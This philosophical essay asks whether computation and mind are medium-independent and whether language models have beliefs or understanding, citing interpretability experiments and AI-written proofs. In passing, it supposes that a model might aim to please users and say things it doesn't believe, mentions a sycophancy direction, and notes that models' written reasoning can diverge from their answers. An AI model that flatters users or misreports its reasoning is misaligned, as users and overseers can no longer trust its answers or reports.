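The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has given the best-known defense of the idea that computation doesn't depend on its material. In a 2020 book, he called computation *medium-independent*, meaning that even its inputs and outputs can be physically realized in many ways. Catching mice isn't medium-independent, because mousetraps work in different ways but all have to handle mice. An adding machine, by contrast, can take its numbers as voltages, beads or gear positions.

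Polger and Shapiro objected that this makes the argument circular. To learn that thinking is medium-independent in this sense, we would already have to know that it has many realizers, which the argument was supposed to prove.

Piccinini's best reply is his 2015 definition of medium independence, which doesn't mention realizers. Computations process *vehicles*, such as voltages or the trains of pulses that neurons send. A vehicle is medium-independent if the rule for processing it depends only on differences between its parts along certain dimensions, and not on its other physical properties. He and Andrea Scarantino had suggested that for neurons the relevant dimension is mainly the rate of the pulses.

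Polger and Shapiro answered that every causal explanation ignores some physical properties. The color of a ball doesn't affect how it rolls down a slope, but nobody concludes that rolling is a computation. They added that vehicles must still share the properties the rule depends on, so they may all belong to one physical kind.

Both points are fair against the definition alone, but nobody has to rely on a definition, because engineers have built the alternatives. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) surveys neural computation in photonic circuits, mechanical materials, chemical reactions and living tissue, among other media. For example, a unit with inputs of 2 and 1 and weights of 3 and 4 has a weighted sum of 10. A digital chip computes this by switching transistors through the steps of binary arithmetic. A memristive chip, which stores weights as electrical conductances, can do it with almost no steps.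 It applies 0.2 volts to a conductance of 3 millisiemens and 0.1 volts to one of 4 millisiemens. This produces currents of 0.6 and 0.4 milliamperes, which add up to 1 milliampere where the wires join, representing 10 at this scale.

By Polger and Shapiro's test, the weighted sum seems to have two realizers, because the chips compute it in relevantly different ways. It doesn't follow that *recognition* has two realizers. If recognition depends on how the sums are organized, how the chips add matters no more than whether a corkscrew is steel or aluminum. An identity theorist who counts N's organization as physical can therefore accept medium independence for artificial networks. Whether it also holds for brains depends on whether neurons respond to only a few features of their pulses.

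### What neurons do besides fire

Rosa Cao thinks they don't. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argued that the brain's processing of information is so entangled with its metabolism that few other materials could do the same job. Her argument begins from functionalism itself:

1. What makes something a realizer of a mental state is what it does.
2. The parts of a brain do much more than send all-or-nothing electrical pulses.
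3. A realizer would have to do all of these things together, and at the right speed.
4. The more a part has to do, the fewer things can do it.
5. So a brain's full functional organization probably has few possible realizers, and perhaps only biological ones.

Most of her evidence concerns the second step. The molecule ATP supplies cells with energy, but neurons and other brain cells also use it as a signal. Nitric oxide, a gas, spreads through brain tissue instead of passing from one neuron to the next at a junction, and it changes how easily nearby neurons fire. Astrocytes, which many people once thought were only support cells, directly control some behaviors in fruit flies, including startle responses.

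These facts complicate a well-known thought experiment. In 1980, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's brain cells one by one with chips that kept each cell's inputs and outputs the same. Besides sending pulses, each chip would have to release and respond to the right chemicals, and change with use as the cell does. A chip could try to simulate the chemistry instead. But simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, so simulating a whole brain in real time might be physically impossible.

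Cao gives an example of how a function can limit its realizers indirectly. The brain's grayish-pink color isn't one of its functions, but there may be no set of materials that looks green and can do everything a brain does.

Thagard (2022) reached a similar conclusion from the trade-off between energy and information in *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism*. Energy use alone is weaker evidence than Cao's point about speed, because a process that uses a thousand times more energy may still perform the same function. Cao can say that a substitute that is too slow fails to perform the same function, since people have to react to the world in time.

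Her fourth step is plausible, but the third raises the question of which of a neuron's many effects are like a heart's pumping and which are like its thumping sound. An artificial heart has to pump blood, but it doesn't have to thump. Which effects matter probably varies from one mental state to another. Stress hormones strengthen people's memory of upsetting events, so a theory of human memory that left out this chemistry would miss something psychologists want to explain. But slow chemical changes may hardly matter when someone names a cat in a photograph shown for a tenth of a second.

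Cao allows for this. Her doubts apply mainly to the full set of states that make up an animal's ordinary mental life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific abilities under restricted conditions, and she describes some networks for vision, hearing and language as relatively successful alternative realizations of narrow abilities. The standard she had proposed with Yamins also applied to one ability at a time.

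So her argument shows only that the image network lacks the fine-grained function of recognizing cats, which includes everything the person's visual system does while recognizing a cat. The network can still share a coarser function with the person. If psychologists need the fine-grained function to define recognition, the network and the person don't share a mental kind, so this isn't a case of multiple realization. If the coarse function is enough, they may share a mental kind, but then a wider range of physical states can realize it, and the identity theorist has to show that those states belong to one physical kind.

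Cao considers herself a functionalist. On her view, living cells matter because of what they do. She points out that a functionalist and an identity theorist could agree about which actual systems have minds, but for different reasons. An identity theorist who adopts her evidence gets the one-to-one match that Putnam thought so improbable. But the match holds only for mental states whose full biological function matters, and an artificial network will have few, if any, of those.

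### Consciousness as a separate question

None of this settles whether a network has experiences, because Cao explicitly set consciousness aside and Polger and Shapiro were writing about cognition. Ned Block addresses experience directly in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, which appeared online in 2025 and is listed among his 2026 publications.

Computational theories of consciousness assume that having the right causal role is enough. Block thinks the realizer may matter too, and that people have neglected this possibility. According to Pelczar, biology makes a functional contribution on Cao's view, while on Block's view its contribution isn't functional. Pelczar describes both as views about consciousness, though Cao's article was about functional organization.

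Block's most specific evidence comes from evolution. Comb jellies, which may belong to the oldest branch of the animal family tree, have a nervous system that is almost entirely electrical. Animals that people consider likely to be conscious, from insects to mammals, combine electrical signals with chemical ones. Perhaps consciousness needs the combination. But chemical signaling may instead just make learning easier, which would explain why animals that have it behave in more complex ways. Block is aware of this alternative, and a single split in the family tree can't rule it out.

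In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block explained why he treats consciousness differently from reasoning. A machine can simulate water freezing without anything in it freezing, but a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning arguably does reason. He said that nobody knows whether consciousness is more like freezing or more like reasoning, and that he finds it as plausible that consciousness requires biology as that it doesn't.

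Block doesn't think the material itself matters. He told Carroll that a different set of ions might be good enough if it supported similar mechanisms. This puts him close to an identity theorist whose physical kinds are coarse-grained but more specific than "computation". An ordinary image network wouldn't belong to such a kind, but a future device with the right mechanisms could. Anil Seth is stricter. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, although he thinks artificial consciousness would become more plausible as AI became more brainlike or lifelike.

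Block's critics have asked what the special mechanism is. The October 2025 blog post *Does consciousness require biology* adds that every realizer fills some causal role at a lower level, so the dispute is about which level matters. That seems right, and it makes Block's question one about grain. But experiments that could settle the grain for recognition would miss a mechanism that affected experience without changing what people say or do.

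In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, Godfrey-Smith does name a mechanism, rhythmic electrical oscillations across the membranes of living cells, which he thinks artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce. Researchers could look for these oscillations, but they would face the same obstacle in showing that the oscillations matter to experience itself.

Chirimuuta (2026), in *Evidencing Biological Naturalism*, rejects the choice between role and realizer. She argues that in living, conscious beings the two are too closely related for the role to exist independently of its medium. Her main evidence is that processing that depends on its medium uses less energy. This is a good reason to expect that evolution made brains that way, and so to doubt that Piccinini's definition fits them. It less clearly rules out a machine that fills the same role but uses more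 energy. If she is right that the role can't be separated from living tissue, a network made of another material has no shared role to fill. Multiple realization would then fail for consciousness, whether or not the realizer contributes something of its own.

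## Attributing belief and understanding to language models (2023–2026)

A language model is a network that engineers train to predict how a text continues. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It updates these lists layer by layer, then gives a probability for every possible next token. To write a reply, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers turns the model into a chatbot.

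People often say that a chatbot believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, or that it understands a proof. An identity theorist has less evidence for classifying these states than for classifying the state of seeing a cat. Researchers could compare image networks with recordings from known visual areas, but nobody has identified the brain state that is believing something about Canberra. Place thought belief and understanding were dispositions, so he didn't expect to find one. Most philosophers who write about language models define a belief by what it does or by how well it explains behavior, so their conclusions don't directly support or refute an identity between beliefs and brain states.

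### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI* in 2026, asked whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They split this into two questions: whether a model has internal states that represent the world, and whether it has stable dispositions to act. For representation, they collected five conditions from rival theories:

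- *Information:* the state is a sign of some fact, as smoke is a sign of fire.
- *Causal power:* the state affects what the system does.
- *Reasoning:* the state affects behavior in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
- *Structure:* relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent, as on a map.
- *Selection:* a process like evolution shaped the state to carry its information.

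Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The training data included neither the rules nor the board. Players flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which color is on a given square. Li's team trained a *probe*, a second small network that predicts from the model's activations alone whether each square is black, white or empty. Its error rate was as low as 1.7%.

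That result meets the information condition, but the activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to compute the board from that list. So the researchers altered the activations until they represented a disc as the other color. The model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board, which shows that it uses this information. It also made legal moves in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of its training.

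Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models can meet the other conditions too. For structure, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3, an early model trained only on text, was given examples of "north" and "east" on a grid and could then use "south" and "west" correctly. For selection, they point out that training keeps the weights that reduce errors, much as evolution keeps traits that help an organism survive.

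The evidence is weakest for reasoning. Later researchers found that Othello-GPT relies partly on a large collection of local rules that each apply only to certain arrangements of discs. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that this makes its behavior look less psychological. They also accept that a system can meet the conditions to a degree, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly.

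### Whether a model is stable enough to believe anything

Believing something takes more than representing it, because beliefs also guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two accounts of belief. *Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behavior, regardless of its internal workings. *Representationalists* hold that believing something requires an internal state that represents it and plays the right role in the system.

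A chatbot mostly produces text, but people also do a great deal by writing, and Goldstein and Levinstein think a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs. They find coding agents more impressive. These systems use language models to divide a task into steps, write and test software, and revise their plan when a test fails. But a user sets an agent's goal, the agent often starts each session with no memory of the last, and its training may conflict with its instructions.

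Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behavior. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, in which case Lewis's relevant population would consist of conversations, not copies. Another is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. They conclude that models represent the world, but that it is an open question whether models have beliefs and desires.

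Newer evidence suggests that instability is less of a problem for the most capable models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested models in screening for kidney disease, playing Werewolf (a game of hidden identities) and forecasting the results of social science experiments, using 16 prompts that asked for different kinds of answers or decisions. The researchers could reconstruct the most capable models' behavior across all 16 prompts from a single underlying state, with scores above 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

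This is about as much evidence as an interpretationist could want, at least in these settings. An identity theorist could still ask for more, because a state that researchers infer from behavior may not correspond to any single state of the network. Sixteen separate mechanisms that happened to agree would produce the same score.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how strong a belief is from how stable it is alongside the model's other beliefs. In its tests, the models' representations rarely met the paper's formal standard of coherence exactly. That alone doesn't rule out belief, since people's probability judgments often contradict each other too.

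Type identity theorists also have to decide where in a model a belief would be. A sleeping person still believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, although her brain isn't using the information. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's weights store its lasting representations, while its activations contain the ones it is using. If so, the theorist needs two identities, one between stored belief and some feature of the weights, and one between active belief and a pattern of activity. This distinction also answers an argument against attributing beliefs to models, based on the philosopher Grace Helton's claim that a believer must be able to change her mind. A model's activations can change in response to new evidence in the conversation, even though its weights don't.

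### Altering what a model treats as true

A model can represent the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia without treating it as true, for instance when a user asks for a common geographical mistake. So researchers have looked for an internal state that distinguishes the claims a model treats as true from those it only represents.

A simple method is to record a layer's activity for many true and many false statements, then subtract the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones. Suppose two units average (4, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The difference is (3, −1). Adding this to the activity for a typical false statement gives (4, 1), the typical activity for a true one. Researchers call this *steering*.

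*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on several language models. The models labeled statements as true or false, with or without an accompanying text. The researchers found a direction like the one in the example, steered the models along it towards "true" or "false", and counted how often the label switched. It switched in almost all cases, except in the Qwen models. On one group of statements, it switched 100% of the time even for Qwen.

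This is much better evidence than a probe alone, but steering might switch a model's label only by changing which word the model was about to say. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction that predicted, just before a model answered a factual question, whether it would say "yes". In a short prompt, steering along this direction pushed the model towards "yes" on every question, whether or not that was the correct answer. During longer conversations about consciousness or chakras, the same steering could have the opposite effect.

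*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses a similar problem using "belief states", which are sets of probabilities for the hidden conditions that might be producing a text. Suppose a machine prints letters and has two hidden settings. In both, the next letter is equally likely to be A or B, but the letter after that is always A in one setting and always B in the other. A model that tracks the setting has information that its prediction of the next letter doesn't contain. The researchers found that steering models in directions that left the next prediction unchanged still had a distinctive effect on the models' internal representations. So steering can affect more than the next word, though probabilities for a hidden setting are much simpler than a belief about Australia.

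*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends controlling such experiments by reversing the labels on matched statements, rewording statements without changing the facts, and applying equally strong interventions in random directions. Reversing the labels matters because earlier probes did worse than chance on the negations of statements they had learned to classify, as Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Those probes may have learned to detect something like "a simple, positive sentence found on Wikipedia".

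The survey also lists four standards that Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for a belief-like state. It should be accurate, it should be consistent with the model's other such states, researchers should be able to read it the same way for every subject, and the model should use it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests the last two together. The researchers found one general direction for truth and several specific to particular domains, and added each to a model's activity at layer 15. Most of the specific directions made the model more truthful, by an average of 0.05 on the researchers' measure. The general direction made it less truthful, and a direction specific to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, reduced truthfulness even more.

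Researchers can therefore read truth from both the general and the specific directions, but the model seems to rely on most of the specific ones and not on the general one. If this is right, "treating something as true" may be several physical states even within one set of weights, which makes local reduction harder. The results from long conversations make it harder still. If the same push has opposite effects at different points in a conversation, then in Kim's law, S → (M ↔ P), either S must include the conversation as well as the fixed weights, or P must be something more complicated than a direction.

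Researchers could test for belief better by altering a state once and looking for effects on many tasks than by checking whether the model labels a statement true or false. Suppose they made a model treat "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as false, then asked it to plan an ambassador's trip to meet the Australian government. If only its label for the statement had changed, the model would still book a flight to Canberra. If it booked a flight elsewhere, wrote a matching itinerary and corrected a colleague who mentioned Canberra, the altered state would play much more of the role of a belief.

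*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers can't identify beliefs from internal states alone and should start with behavior in the settings where a system operates. This seems like the right place to start, since researchers have to decide which behavior would express a belief before they look for the state behind it. But the belief could still be more than the behavior that expresses it.

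### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers uses the term *quasi-belief* to discuss these systems without first settling whether they have minds. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behavior, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something with the corresponding belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers's term does not assume that they are right about what belief is. If a chatbot answers questions about Canberra correctly and books the right flight, it has the quasi-belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

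Quasi-belief is a wider category that may contain both people and models, although the word sounds like kind splitting, with beliefs for people and quasi-beliefs for machines. People are also interpretable as believers, so by this definition they have quasi-beliefs too. In the abstract of a May 2026 talk, Chalmers wrote that language models are "at least" quasi-agents, which leaves open whether their beliefs are also genuine. Quasi-belief is closest to the cautious form of the behavior restriction, because it describes what people and models share in their behavior without implying a shared psychological state.

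Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objected that the category is too broad. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, turned people's statements into questions, so one could say that it had a quasi-desire to learn more about them. Congdon felt that ELIZA and a language model differ in quality, not just degree. Chalmers could answer that an interpretation of ELIZA soon fails, whereas one of a language model keeps working across thousands of topics. That difference is large, but it is still a difference in behavior, so anyone who thinks the important difference is inside the systems needs another concept.

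In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems, because mental words refer to "psychoneural" causes that these systems lack. He proposes a separate category for them. This is the closest to identity theory of the views discussed here, but it depends on a claim about what mental words refer to, and Lewis held that they can refer to different states in different kinds of creature. DeVita would also need findings that hold for human believers but not for models to show that the division is scientifically useful.

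*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), by contrast, argues that our ordinary habit of attributing beliefs, desires and knowledge to language models gives us some reason to think they have them, though further evidence could overturn it. The argument covers these states only when they are understood in "metaphysically undemanding terms", and the paper recommends more caution about attributing consciousness. Place could have agreed, because he held that beliefs are dispositions. An identity theorist who follows Armstrong can't, because Armstrong held that a belief is a brain state and that behaving like a believer isn't enough.

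### What understanding would be identical with

Understanding a proof is harder to fit into the identity theory than believing something, because understanding is a capacity, or several. Someone who understands a proof can explain why a step is necessary, spot an error and adapt the argument to a similar problem. She keeps these abilities while thinking about something else, so her understanding cannot be a passing brain state.

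A lump of sugar is soluble even when it is dry. Armstrong held that a disposition like this is the physical state that underlies it, in this case the sugar's structure. On this model, understanding would be a lasting structure in the brain, and its counterpart in a network would be in the weights. But two mathematicians may understand the same proof in different ways, one through pictures and the other through algebra, so even among people there may be no single structure for understanding it.

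Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, avoid treating understanding as a single thing. They start from the idea that to understand is to grasp how things are connected, and grade a model by the internal mechanism that makes the connections:

| Grade | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One direction responds to many descriptions of the same thing | A direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet |
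| State of the world | The model links such directions into facts and may update them as things change | Othello-GPT's record of the board |
| Principled | A compact circuit replaces many memorized cases | A small network's method for modular addition |

The direction for the Golden Gate Bridge activated on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When researchers held this activation at ten times its normal maximum and entered a question about the model's physical form, the model generated text describing itself as the bridge.

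Neel Nanda and his colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers return to zero at a set point, like hours on a clock. They set that point at 113, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. The network soon gave the right answer for every sum in its training data but failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle. Each step is 360 ÷ 113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 55 becomes 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2. These add up to 401.4 degrees, one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, which is the angle for 13. The network did this on several circles at once, because one circle doesn't separate 13 clearly enough from 12 and 14. The researchers disabled this circuit at various points in training to measure what the network could do from memory, then disabled everything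 else to measure what the circuit could do alone. They found that the circuit had formed before the sudden improvement, which came as the network discarded the memorized answers.

Here the difference between memorizing and understanding is physical, and researchers can test for it. An identity theorist could use it to propose that understanding a rule is a coarse-grained kind, namely having one reusable process that produces the answers instead of a separate record of each. People who have learned the rule may also have such a process, even if theirs doesn't use rotation.

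Beckmann and Queloz call large models a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work side by side. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is near 92, another determines that it ends in 95, and a third determines that the last digit is 5. In an experiment on logic, researchers found a circuit that handled the form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms could override it when the premises were implausible. So a model might contain the circuit for a rule and still answer from memory or from a shallow association.

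People also take shortcuts and judge arguments better when the conclusion is believable. But Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing a shortcut and replacing it with a principle. They conclude that models can understand, and they call for conceptions of understanding that aren't tied to the human case. This proposal looks like a mild form of kind splitting, though they argue from what the mechanisms do and not from any theory about brains.

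### The VP ≠ VNP proof

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them that month in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are

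determinant = ad − bc,

permanent = ad + bc.

For a 20 by 20 grid, each formula has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. A shortcut computes the determinant in only a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires for ordinary numbers grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

A defender of the behavior restriction can accept that the proofs are correct, since both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the steps before it. But Lean would also accept the same steps from someone who had copied them without understanding them. On her view, the models and human mathematicians share the task of proving theorems, but correct proofs alone don't show that they share anything psychological.

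The defender can't say that the models remembered the proof, because none existed. They also couldn't have found it by blind search, since a proof with 100 steps and only ten plausible options for each would leave 10^100 sequences to try. Something in the systems must have guided them towards the right steps. The defender can grant this too, and say that habits learned from thousands of other proofs guided them. But mathematicians also get much of their skill from other proofs, so she needs evidence that the two kinds of guidance differ.

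In their survey, Millière and Buckner distinguish performance from competence, since a system can succeed for the wrong reasons, such as by relying on a superficial pattern that happens to go with the right answers. They also discuss the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer. Researchers have found that whether this reasoning is valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. That is a good reason not to treat a model's notes as a record of how it found a proof, but it doesn't count against the proof itself, which has to be valid line by line.

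Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish applying a principle learned in training from discovering a new one while working on a problem. They judged that discovery was usually much harder for models. The 2026 proofs are hard to reconcile with that judgment, at least in mathematics.

To test whether a system can do more than produce this proof, one could ask it which step fails in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same in that arithmetic, so *ad* − *bc* equals *ad* + *bc*, and the determinant's shortcut also computes the permanent. Any correct proof that the permanent has no shortcut must therefore fail there, and someone who understands the proof should be able to find the step where it does.

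A correct answer would still be behavior, and the defender could say that the model had picked it up from a textbook. Stronger evidence would come from inside:

- Researchers find a state that represents the proof's central idea before the model writes it down. When they alter that state, the later steps change in a way that fits the altered idea.
- Disabling one circuit prevents the model from writing the proof, finding the step that fails when 1 + 1 = 0, and adapting the argument to a related problem, while its memory for standard theorems survives.
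- Disabling the weights that mainly support recitation leaves all three abilities intact. Researchers have already separated recitation from more general abilities, such as logical reasoning, in this way.

Results like these would count against the claim that the model shares only a task with mathematicians, because one structure would support several of the abilities that make up understanding. They wouldn't show that a mathematician's brain has the same structure. The claim that they share only a task would be much stronger if researchers instead found a separate mechanism for each ability. Researchers can't settle this from the published proofs, since a proof doesn't record how anyone found it.

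### Verdicts that matter and verdicts about words

The four answers give these verdicts on a model that says that Canberra is the capital and writes a correct proof:

| Answer | "The model believes that Canberra is the capital" | "The model understands the proof" | What the verdict predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local reduction | True if some state of this type of model has the role of that belief | True if a structure in its weights supports the abilities that make up understanding | Altering that state or structure has similar effects in every copy |
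| Coarse-grained kind | True only if the state also fits a physical description that covers human belief | True only if the model and mathematicians share such an organization | Many findings about people hold for the model |
| Kind splitting | True only with a qualifier, or false | True only with a qualifier, or false | Few findings about people hold for the model |
| Behavior restriction | Unsupported by what the model says | Unsupported by the proof | In the cautious version, nothing; in the strong version, no shared process will turn up |

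Some of these disagreements lead to different predictions about a model. For example, people often keep relying on a news report after learning that it was false. Someone who puts human and model beliefs in one coarse-grained kind should expect the same of a model, while someone who splits the kind has no reason to. Researchers can apply the carry-over test here by giving a model a report, retracting it and seeing whether it still affects the model's answers.

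Whether a model has beliefs also matters to ordinary users. If one state guides everything the model does with a fact, correcting that fact once should also correct its summaries, code and travel plans in the same conversation, but if the model has only a collection of separate habits, the user may have to correct each one. Whether a model understands a proof it wrote matters to a user deciding whether to trust it to repair the proof.

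Other disagreements are only about words. An interpretationist who says that a model believes something and a follower of Chalmers who says that it quasi-believes it apply the same definition to the same behavior, so they expect the same things of the model. A local reductionist and someone who treats model belief as a separate kind may also agree on every internal mechanism and on which findings about humans also hold for the model. If one then says "belief" and the other says "model belief", the choice may affect what readers assume, but not what either expects the model to do.

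### What the identity theory adds

Identity theory doesn't specify what role a state must have to be a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein's five conditions come from theories of representation, and Beckmann and Queloz's grades from theories of understanding. An identity theorist has to take criteria like these from another theory before she can look for the physical state.

An interpretationist can accept that a model has a belief once that belief explains its behavior across 16 prompts. A type identity theorist also needs to find one physical state or organization that is present in all 16 cases. She can test for it by altering a candidate state and checking whether all 16 answers change together. If they do, "the model believes this" describes something in the machine as well as a pattern in its outputs. If each answer depends on a different state, she should deny that the model has a single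 belief there, even though its behavior is coherent.

A type identity theorist may also disagree with theorists who think belief requires selection. Suppose a faulty disk produced, by chance, a file with exactly the same weights as a trained model. This copy would run the same way and give the same answers. A strict selection theorist would say that its states represent nothing, because no training shaped them. But if a belief is a type of physical state, the copy has every belief that the trained model has.

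To show that a person and a model have the *same* kind of belief, researchers would also have to find the state in the person, which is harder than finding it in the model. They can overwrite a model's activations, run the same question again and compare the answers, but they cannot do this with a person's belief about Canberra.
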